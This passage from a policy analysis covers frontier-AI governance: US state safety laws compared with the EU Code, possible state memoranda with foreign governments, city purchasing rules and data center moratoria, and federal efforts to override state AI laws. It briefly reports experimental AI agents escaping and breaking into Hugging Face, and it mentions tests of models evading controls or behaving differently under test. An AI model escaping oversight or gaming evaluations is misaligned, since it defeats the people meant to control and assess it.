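| Outside checks | Illinois only: a yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
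| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours or 15 days, and 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer could therefore write one safety framework and use most of it under both the state laws and the European rules, but would have to add a discussion of manipulation and fundamental rights for Europe. The state laws require summaries of the risks from using a model internally, while the European duties mainly concern models on the market.

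CSIS attributes the similarities between the American state laws and Europe's rules to a small group of experts and companies that took part in both processes, rather than to states simply copying Europe. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and then led the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead the Code's work on transparency and coauthored the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The threshold based on training operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

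The difference in thresholds matters because most of the largest known models fall between them. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI knew of about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26, according to CSIS. A model between the two thresholds falls outside the state laws but comes under the heaviest European duties as soon as its developer puts it on the market. Such models may include most of those that Anthropic released in 2026.

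The penalties differ even more. For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, an EU fine of 3% would be $150 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer that follows a common framework mainly to avoid fines has much more reason to worry about EU penalties than California's.

### OpenAI's request to accept the Code

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter asking him to formally use this overlap. According to excerpts in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025), OpenAI wanted the state to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or when they have a safety agreement with a federal agency.

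OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it argued that California should not make companies do similar work twice. It added that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, which were unlikely to obey them. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because it had lobbied to weaken the Code before signing and its proposal would have let compliance with the Code satisfy California too.

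California did not adopt the proposal. SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports, but not European ones.

If California accepted the Code, safety staff could spend less time rewriting the same information for different governments. California would also get more than its own law provides, because the Code calls for outside evaluation of models and covers models with as little as a tenth of the computing power of the state's threshold. A small state office could use the AI Office's work instead of trying to repeat it.

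OpenAI's version had a serious flaw, however, because it equated signing the Code with following it. A company could sign, ignore its commitments and still claim to comply in California until European officials acted. If they chose not to act, perhaps because of a trade dispute with Washington, California's attorney general might have no case. A voluntary testing agreement with a federal agency would be an even weaker substitute, since a company can agree to tests without publishing a safety framework.

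California would also lose control over its own standard, because the Commission could weaken the Code without any Californian official having a vote. The public could lose information too, because much of what developers send to the AI Office stays confidential, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks with only limited redactions.

True mutual acceptance is unlikely for now, because Europe would gain little from it. A framework that meets only California's requirements leaves out some risks that European rules cover, and most state laws don't require outside evaluation. Denmark or Spain also could not accept such a framework on their own, since the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these duties.

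California could get most of the benefit by accepting the safety documents developers prepare for the EU without adopting European regulators' judgment of them. A developer would file its European framework and model report in California, add anything else SB 53 requires, and publish the result. The attorney general could still sue if the documents were false or the company did not follow its framework. California would have to change its rules, but it would not need an agreement with the EU and could reverse the change at any time.

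### How Australia canceled Victoria's agreements with China

The partner's national government may also object. Australia has the clearest law on this, the Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020. It followed a dispute over the state of Victoria's agreements on joining China's Belt and Road Initiative, a program of infrastructure investment abroad. Victoria had signed a memorandum in 2018 and a framework agreement in 2019 with China's National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that has also signed climate memoranda with California.

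Under the act, an Australian state needs the foreign minister's approval before it negotiates or signs an arrangement with a foreign national government. The state only has to notify the minister of other arrangements, such as one with a foreign province. City councils and most public universities must also report their arrangements with foreign governments. The minister can cancel any of these arrangements if it harms Australia's foreign relations or is inconsistent with its foreign policy.

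The minister has wide discretion. The act covers arrangements that are not legally binding, so Victoria could not protect its memorandum by calling it a statement of intent. The foreign policy the minister relies on does not have to be public or even written down.

In April 2021, four months after the act took effect, Foreign Minister Marise Payne canceled both of Victoria's Belt and Road agreements and two older education agreements the state had made with Iran and Syria. Victoria had no power to keep any of them in force. China called the decision provocative, and in May it suspended a regular economic dialogue with Australia.

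Supporters of the act argue that the whole country bears the diplomatic consequences of agreements one state signs, and that a foreign power can use deals with states to weaken the national position. China's retaliation against Australia as a whole supports part of this argument. Critics object to the minister's broad powers, and universities complained about the paperwork. The threat of cancellation can also discourage a state from proposing a useful agreement.

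Under the Australian law, one minister can end a state's agreement with a foreign government without going to court. The American government has no comparable power. When it wanted to end California's carbon market agreement with Quebec, it had to sue, and it lost.

If Victoria and California signed a memorandum to exchange methods for testing frontier models, Victoria would have to notify Australia's foreign minister but would not need approval, because California is not a national government. The minister could still end the memorandum later. California might prefer to sign with Australia's national government, as it did on climate in 2023, but the US federal government would be more likely to object to that.

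### What other subnational governments may sign

In Germany, the states (Länder) may make treaties with foreign countries on subjects where they have power to legislate, but only with the federal government's consent. They can sign non-binding texts more freely, as Baden-Württemberg did with the Under2 climate memorandum. Federal consent would not help them much on frontier AI, because the European Commission enforces the rules for the most capable models.

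Belgium's regions and language communities have unusually broad powers to make treaties. They can make them on any subject they control, subject to approval by their own parliaments. The federal government can object only on limited grounds, for example if Belgium does not recognize the other party. Flanders could therefore make a treaty on AI safety research. It could not make one with California, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so the two would have to settle for a memorandum.

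Canada's national government makes treaties, but a 1937 court ruling prevents the national parliament from using a treaty to legislate on subjects that belong to the provinces. The provinces must therefore carry out many international commitments themselves, and they also sign hundreds of their own arrangements.

Quebec has been the most active in making agreements with foreign governments. In 2008 it agreed with France on a procedure for recognizing each other's professional qualifications, and the bodies that license each profession then worked out the details. A similar procedure for AI auditors would be easier to defend than automatic acceptance of foreign qualifications, because each licensing body could compare the required skills before admitting anyone from abroad.

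Chinese cities and provinces depend much more on their national government, which makes China's treaties. They need approval from above to sign formal foreign agreements, but they sign many. GO-Biz lists 40 agreements with China since 2013, including several with Beijing and Shanghai and others with national ministries and a state-owned energy company. With central approval, Shanghai could sign a memorandum on testing AI models.

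California would learn little from such a memorandum about whether Shanghai's regulators could act against a Chinese developer when the central government disagreed. The memorandum would also alarm Washington far more than a climate agreement would. The most plausible subjects for it are ones that would not help either side build more capable models, such as a common way to describe accidents.

### What an AI safety memorandum could deliver now

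A memorandum can produce practical help without a treaty or a joint agency when both governments already have the people to provide it. In 2023, California and British Columbia signed one on fighting wildfires. In 2025, British Columbia sent incident management experts to the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, and California's fire agency sent personnel to British Columbia, according to the California Governor's Office (2026).

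For AI, the easiest equivalent would be a staff exchange with the UK AI Security Institute. Californian officials could learn how the institute tests whether a model helps with weapons or evades its controls. British law does not give the institute power to require incident reports from companies, so it could learn how a regulator with that power uses them. New York's new AI office might be an even better partner than California's emergency office, because its main job will be to supervise developers.

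The governments could also agree on emergency contacts and a standard form for describing incidents. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt, but SB 53 has no general category for such a breach. If a European official learned that agents had escaped from a company in San Francisco, the official could call to alert California, where the company did not have to report the escape. But European law may not cover an experimental model that the company has never released, so some escapes could go unreported in both places.

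Sharing the reports themselves is harder, and California would probably have to amend SB 53 first. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under a suitable confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether a US state agency would qualify. The privacy agency's declaration with Britain has rules on written consent and continuing confidentiality that could serve as a starting point.

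Joint testing could begin with methods and models that are already public. Researchers in Britain and California could run the same tests separately, compare results and find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Testing unreleased models would be harder, because a memorandum cannot require a company to provide them.

The federal government has better access to frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS. The federal government can also block foreign testers. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A similar order could stop a joint test in California even if the developer, the state and the foreign government all supported it.

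A memorandum of this kind would not require developers to do anything, and a new governor could end it with a letter. Newsom will leave office less than a year into the British memorandum's five-year term. California's legislature could make the cooperation more durable by instructing an AI regulator to work with foreign counterparts and listing what it may share, much as state law already instructs the privacy agency to cooperate abroad.

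## What cities can use: purchasing rules and building permits

Cities have little power to regulate the companies that build frontier models, but they buy software and control what gets built within their borders. As a buyer, San José started the GovAI Coalition, in which public agencies ask AI suppliers the same questions. Other cities and counties have used their power over land to pause construction of data centers, where developers train and run their models.

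### Why cities rarely regulate developers directly

An American city gets its powers from its state, which can also take them away. In Texas, counties have only the powers that the state constitution delegates to them. Cities with broad "home rule" charters can do anything their charters authorize that doesn't violate state or federal law, according to Husch Blackwell's *Regulatory Consistency Act Would Bring Sweeping Changes for Local Governments in Texas*. A 2023 law, HB 2127, reduced those powers by barring local rules in fields that nine state legal codes already cover, including business, labor and property. City attorneys would have to check new and existing ordinances case by case, the San Antonio Report wrote.

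Like California, Illinois overrides city rules on frontier AI. SB 315 makes regulating frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* proposed deleting another sentence in the bill, which would have stopped cities from regulating how businesses disclose AI use to consumers. Some legislators evidently objected less to local consumer rules than to local rules on frontier models.

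New York's frontier law doesn't mention local rules, so New York City may have more room to regulate. The city already requires bias audits of some hiring software under Local Law 144. A court could still decide that a detailed state law on frontier developers rules out a local one, and the legislature could amend the law to say so.

Most cities also lack the staff to supervise a developer. In slides for new members, the GovAI Coalition (2025) suggested that each agency ask an existing employee to volunteer as its "AI Expert", and said the person need not know much about AI yet. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that San José itself had a $56 million budget deficit and a targeted hiring freeze in April 2026.

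### What the GovAI Coalition asks of suppliers

The GovAI Coalition began after suppliers hesitated to tell San José how their products handled privacy and data. Officials elsewhere had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. It published its first templates in March 2024. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, as Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*. Members come from seven countries, according to GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026*, but American agencies hold all the board seats.

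That April, San José's council voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Macasero reports that board members would serve as individuals rather than represent their cities, and the coalition plans to raise some of its money from private sponsors. If AI suppliers become sponsors, they will help fund the group that drafts the requirements their customers set for them.

The GovAI Coalition's main tools are a fact sheet and a set of standard contract clauses. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for the supplier, covering the data used to train and test a product, its accuracy and biases, when it performs badly, and whether a person can overrule it. More than 300 public bodies use the fact sheet. Some may require it from every bidder, while others ask for it only in early conversations.

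The clauses turn those answers into contractual duties. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes them as an addendum to the purchase agreement. They require the supplier to keep its fact sheet accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias effectively. The GovAI Coalition lists eleven headings in all, including human oversight, incident response and auditing.

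The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* contains an addendum with nearly the same headings. If translation software bought by the District starts to garble housing notices, for example, officials can order the supplier to stop using it immediately. If the supplier doesn't resolve the problem promptly, the District can set a ten-day deadline, after which the supplier must prove that the system is fixed or concede that it is unsuitable. The District can also audit the supplier's relevant work at no extra cost. Any failure to comply with the addendum is a material breach, which would normally let the District end the contract and claim damages.

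Polsky and Doty expected shared terms like these to influence the whole market, because state and local agencies are a large group of customers and companies don't want to build different products for different cities. Carmakers built every car to California's standard for a similar reason. Doty worked on AI for San José at the time. The two wrote in the month the coalition published its templates, so they had no results to report yet.

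### Whether suppliers changed what they do

The results so far are modest. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. They scored each fact sheet from one to three on several subjects. Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 fact sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. More than half of the fact sheets gave no performance results, and one supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test.

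Some suppliers treated the fact sheets as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would use public records laws to get their answers. Many could not answer fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. The coalition's reviewers mostly check fact sheets for completeness, not accuracy. The researchers volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, so their criticism is unlikely to come from hostility.

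The fact sheets led to some useful conversations. One official described a supplier that answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship", and the two then worked on improving the system. This changed one supplier's behavior, not its contract. Kuehnert and colleagues studied disclosures rather than signed agreements, so their work can't show how often suppliers accept the standard clauses or strike them out. The coalition's members had shared more than 100 purchasing contracts by August 2025. Comparing those with the suppliers' usual terms would be a good way to find out.

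The Federation of American Scientists wants states to go further and make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. It warns that some AI contracts run for a decade or more, so a government that doesn't require a fact sheet at the start may wait years for another chance.

### Whether purchasing terms reach frontier risks

These terms deal almost entirely with the uses cities buy. The fact sheet has no question about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or evade its developer's control. The District's audit right covers work done for the District, and its addendum applies to the system it bought. When OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a city with such an addendum could have asked whether its own OpenAI product was safe, but could not have demanded the records of an experiment on models it had not bought.

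Most of the coalition's suppliers also have little influence over frontier AI developers. None of those Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had more than 200 employees. A small company that adds a chatbot to a permit office's website can't make OpenAI or Anthropic test a model differently.

In June 2026, California made a deal that gives state and local agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price, along with training and technical support (Maxwell, 2026, *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*). But a single city is a small customer. A city paying $20 a month for each of 10,000 employees would spend $2.4 million a year, less than 0.5% of the revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer. Hundreds of agencies would have more influence if they all required the same safety clause before buying, but the coalition can't order its members to do that.

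A useful contract clause would require the developer to follow its published safety framework for the model the city buys and to tell the city about any safety incident involving that model. The city could then cancel over a breach without waiting for an attorney general to sue. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws leaves some room for this, since the federal legislation it calls for would not override rules on government purchasing or most rules on data centers.

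A clause about the developer's general conduct would be riskier. The Massachusetts law on Burma that the Supreme Court struck down in *Crosby* was a purchasing rule of this kind. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was regulating the companies rather than managing its own purchases. A California city would also have to argue that its contract terms are not the kind of local rule that SB 53 overrides.

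### How local governments have paused data centers

Local governments have been much bolder with permits. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, and New York had a statewide moratorium. GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings, counted 632 jurisdictions that had taken concrete steps toward a pause that year, including places that had only introduced an ordinance or ordered a staff study.

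DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium on data centers in July 2025, after a company proposed a campus on about 95 acres. The county cited diesel fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible electricity price increases, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026). At least 24 Georgia jurisdictions had adopted pauses by April 2026.

Hill County, Texas, approved a one-year pause on data centers on May 12, 2026, when it faced eight potential projects. Officials feared for the water supply and residents' quality of life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). FOX 4's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the pause exempted projects already under construction and that it was unclear whether the county had the power to adopt it.

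Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped accepting applications for new data centers from June 8 to November 5, 2026, while its staff studied the subject. Existing centers kept operating, and developers could continue building approved projects, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A pause on new data centers mainly affects developers that do not yet have approval. They can wait, challenge the pause in court or look for another site, which may be close by. The pause in Hill County, Texas, for example, covers only land outside town limits (Lee, 2026, *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*). A few pauses last longer than a year or become permanent. Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026 (Azha, 2026, *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*). Groton, Connecticut, followed its one-year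 pause with a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet (AI Now Institute, *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*).

DeKalb and Hill counties gave reasons that had to do with the buildings, not the models inside them. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 would stop all data center construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

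### Whether a permit could require a safe model

A city probably could not attach a condition about model safety to a building permit. Zoning lets a city control how people use land, so permit conditions normally have to address a project's effects on the surrounding area. A data center's noise and water use affect that area, but a model trained there would be just as dangerous if it were trained elsewhere.

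A city can sometimes reach a similar result for a different reason. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the national government, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted on economic grounds. Chicago might likewise refuse a data center because the local grid can't supply it, though the developer's lawyers would search the council's debates for signs that the grid was only a pretext. Demanding proof that the model was safe would conflict with SB 315.

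Temporary moratoria are a poor fit for AI safety too. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that state laws set requirements for them. Local governments usually justify a pause by the time they need to revise their own rules. Eagan, Minnesota, said it needed a year to assess its regulations, but no city can promise to solve AI safety in that time.

Even a lawful permit condition might bind the wrong party. The applicant may be a builder or landlord that rents computers to AI developers and can't see what they run. The condition would also cover only the machines at that site, and a developer could train its model there and run it in another state.

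A developer can move a planned data center fairly easily before construction starts, because training doesn't have to happen near a model's users. The developer needs land, cooling and, above all, a large supply of electricity. If power is scarce, a site that has enough could be hard to replace, which would give the local government more leverage. Once the data center is running, the company can't easily move it, but by then the city has already granted the permit.

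Cities have a better chance with permit conditions that also serve ordinary building safety. They could require a tested emergency power shutoff and a contact who can answer at any hour, both of which would help if there were a fire or if an AI agent escaped. San José could consider these requirements for the data center guidelines it was drafting in August 2026, when residents objected to new projects at a public meeting (Sos, 2026, *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers*).

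### International city networks and council resolutions

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights asks its members to help residents understand AI systems and challenge unfair or biased ones, according to Global Cities Hub's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*. Its recommendations in *Developing a rights-based AI governance at city level* include local AI governance frameworks, guidelines on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) and stronger use of cities' purchasing power. These measures apply to frontier models only where a city buys or uses one, and they put no duties on developers. In 2023, five years after its launch, the coalition was still drafting a *CC4DR City-Members’ Commitment Package* to help cities make concrete commitments.

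Barcelona, London and Amsterdam lead the network's Global Observatory on Urban AI, which began in 2021 (Wray, 2021, *Cities launch ‘observatory’ for ethical AI*). It monitors how member cities regulate and use AI and produces policy standards for them (Barcelona City Council, *Barcelona, London and Amsterdam create the Global Observatory of Artificial Intelligence*). Barcelona's research partner, CIDOB, also maintains an Atlas of Urban AI. At the end of 2023 it listed 165 initiatives in 63 cities, but Klaus and Polsky noted that few of the cities had an overall strategy. A city can use the atlas to learn how others use AI in public services, which is useful for its own purchases, but the atlas does not cover what developers do in their laboratories.

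A city council can also pass a resolution on advanced AI, but one that only urges Congress to act or developers to slow down is not binding. San José's April 2026 resolution had a practical effect only on how the GovAI Coalition organizes itself. A council normally needs an ordinance to bind a company, and the city can be sued over it. In 1988, voters in Oakland, California, approved an ordinance that restricted nuclear weapons work in the city. The federal government sued, and a judge struck it down in 1990.

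## Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

To get rid of a state AI law, the federal government has to persuade a judge to strike it down, as it did with Oakland's nuclear ordinance, unless Congress passes a law that displaces it. The president can't displace a state law by executive order.

An executive order can announce a policy and tell federal agencies how to pursue it, but it doesn't bind state legislatures or AI companies, as Bullock explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. Agencies can sometimes displace state law with their own regulations, but generally only where Congress has given them that power. President Trump has therefore relied on lawsuits, federal grants and phone calls to state legislators.

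### The order of December 11, 2025

In his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national framework instead.

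The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This requirement could threaten the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely mainly on disclosure.

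States on the list would lose access to leftover federal broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order also told agencies to look for other grants they could withhold. A state that already had an offending law might keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

Another provision directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The commission must begin within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. Bullock doubted that the commission has the legal authority to displace state laws, because it regulates communications and courts have not treated AI systems as communications services. He quoted Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who also thought the commission was very unlikely to succeed.

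Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but leave three subjects to the states: child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not among them, though the advisers could add other subjects. Under such a law, a state could refuse to buy a dangerous model for its own agencies but might not be able to make the developer publish a safety framework.

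The order did not stop the states that already had frontier bills under way. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

### Whether the task force has sued over a frontier law

No federal lawsuit against any of the three frontier laws appears to be public. The Justice Department has instead supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in two cases about other subjects.

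In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI-assisted decisions that disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required disclosures about systems used in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring. The department argued that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026). Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one, but a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law, as Sequeira reported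 in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

In the second case, xAI argues that Minnesota's ban on tools that "nudify" pictures of people violates the First Amendment. The ban carries penalties of up to $500,000. In a statement filed on August 18, the department warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

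The equal protection argument against Colorado would be little use against the frontier laws, which don't concern race or sex. A First Amendment challenge is more plausible. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled against laws that forced social media companies to disclose certain information, and a developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework is similar.

A letter from Representatives Evans and Langworthy proposed one frontier law, New York's RAISE Act, as a target, arguing that it makes the state a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. No suit followed, possibly for several reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, so the government would be attacking rules that two leading developers had accepted. The administration also began to take AI risks more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos,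 a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

In November 2026, the Justice Department created another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving the misuse of AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Unlike the first task force, it was not announced as a way to challenge state laws.

### The threat to broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. In June 2025, the Trump administration told states to choose the cheapest bids, including bids for satellite service. That left about $21 billion that states did not need for construction. They hoped to keep it for other purposes, such as modernizing their emergency call systems.

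The Commerce Department missed its March 2026 deadline to list onerous state AI laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In June, Arielle Roth, who runs the broadband program, told a House subcommittee that she had made "no final decision" about the AI condition. Representative Doris Matsui of California replied that Congress had not made the money depend on whether a state regulates AI (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). Matsui co-sponsors a bill to repeal Trump's order.

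In September, Roth's agency allowed states to spend some of the leftover money on a new round of bids, but it still did not say which states would be excluded because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that senators from both parties were pressing for the missing guidance by the end of that month. California accepted its construction grant in November while disputing federal conditions. The dispute was over internet and telephone rules, not AI, according to Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026).

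No state is publicly known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law, but the threat of losing it has influenced legislators, as a debate in Missouri showed.

### Missouri and Tennessee

Missouri had been allotted $1.7 billion. Its approved construction plan cost $814 million, which left almost $900 million at risk. In spring 2026, Republican state senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill to make a person or company legally responsible whenever an AI system caused harm. It would have applied to companies that design AI systems as well as to their users, though it was not a frontier safety law.

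During the debate, Senator Jamie Burger, also a Republican, read Trump's entire order aloud. Nicola correctly answered that "an executive order is not law", but Senator Jason Bean said the bill was not worth risking the state's rural internet money, and the bill stalled. Nicola told a reporter that the opposition came mainly from concern over the broadband funds (Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*, 2026). The White House had also called Nicola to discuss softening the bill, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

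Tennessee's bill was much closer to a frontier safety law. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had proposed transparency duties modeled on those in California and New York, along with protections for children who use chatbots. On April 7, he told a committee that he had amended the bill "at the suggestion of the White House", which had called that morning. Yager said the bill now regulated "only chatbots", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers.

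The narrower Tennessee bill kept the frontier laws' $500 million revenue threshold. According to StateScoop, it applied to chatbots that earned at least $25 million a year and that children were likely to use. A Tennessee official defended it by pointing out that it set no rules for how companies build models.

Nebraska's legislators narrowed a similar bill to cover only chatbots, and frontier bills in Florida and Utah stalled or changed under federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Virginia's legislators also held back because of the threat to broadband funding. The White House concentrated on Republican legislators, so the effect of that threat is hard to separate from party loyalty.

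Withholding the broadband money may be illegal. Bullock compared the plan to the Transportation Department's attempt to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States could make the same three arguments about the broadband money. Bullock thought each was at least plausible but would not predict the result. He added that years of delay might deter a state even if it would eventually win.

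The funding threat also affects states unevenly. Bullock cited the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued that small conservative states with many rural residents need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. If so, the threat won't get the existing frontier laws repealed, but it could keep matching laws from spreading beyond Democratic states.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

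The main legal argument in Trump's order against state AI laws is based on the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate commerce too heavily. The claim that the government dropped in the Quebec case was the foreign-commerce version of this argument.

The test for an excessive burden comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required companies to pack Arizona-grown cantaloupes before shipping them out of state. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement and held that if a state law treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, it stands unless the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

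The Court returned to the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states, where most of the affected farms were. The Court upheld the ban, reasoning that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and that higher compliance costs alone did not make the law unconstitutional.

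The justices disagreed about the reasoning, which is why both sides of the AI dispute can use the case. Three would have abandoned the balancing test, but six wanted to keep it. The four dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the pork producers had a good case under that test. They pointed to a 9.2% cost increase, possible harm to the pigs' health, and effects on farmers who might never sell in California. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also considered the burden substantial, but she voted to uphold the law because she thought judges couldn't weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty.

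#### The case against the frontier laws

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should punish harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. They wrote it before the RAISE Act was weakened, while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

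Their best argument is that a developer may be unable to avoid a state, whereas a pork producer can stop shipping to California. Suppose a Seattle company trains a model and publishes the weights without ever signing a contract with anyone in New York. If another business uses the model in a service for New Yorkers, the RAISE Act might apply to the Seattle company. The company could forbid use in New York, but people could easily get around the ban.

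They also argue that the burden falls mainly on small companies, which have no legal department to write protocols and assessments. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones. The rules might also make AI less safe, if developers spend time on remote catastrophes instead of fixing everyday faults. Roberts had considered a similar non-financial harm in the pork case.

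A 2025 federal appeals court ruling also supports Perault and Ramaswamy's argument. The court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. Perault and Ramaswamy see the same problem when New York makes a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about safety decisions that its staff made entirely outside New York.

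#### The case for the frontier laws

Bullock reads the pork ruling much more broadly. In his view, a state law generally survives unless the state set out to favor its own businesses, and even critics of the frontier laws mostly accept that these laws don't do that. He thinks a state that exempted its own developers from a costly rule would probably lose.

Bullock also thinks the laws would pass the balancing test. In the cantaloupe case, Arizona was protecting its growers' reputation, and the Court noted that the case did not involve safety, an area where states have long had more freedom to regulate. Perault and Ramaswamy say the frontier laws are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature was entitled to reach a different one. He calls the Commerce Clause argument "legally meritless" and predicts that the frontier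 laws will survive.

Bullock has the stronger case on the current laws. New York's revenue threshold now exempts most of the startups a16z was worried about. The insulin ruling is also a poor comparison, because Minnesota controlled the price of sales in other states, while the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish documents. The argument about open weights still applies after the amendments, since even a large developer can't withdraw a published model from New York, but writing a safety framework costs such a company little.

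His confidence may still be too high. Only three justices wanted to stop balancing costs and benefits altogether. Judges may also find it easier to weigh business costs against deaths and property damage than against cruelty to pigs, so Barrett's reason for refusing to balance might not protect an AI law. California, New York and Illinois should therefore collect evidence that their laws reduce risk, rather than rely on a court to assume that they do.

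### An audit duty and a shutdown order

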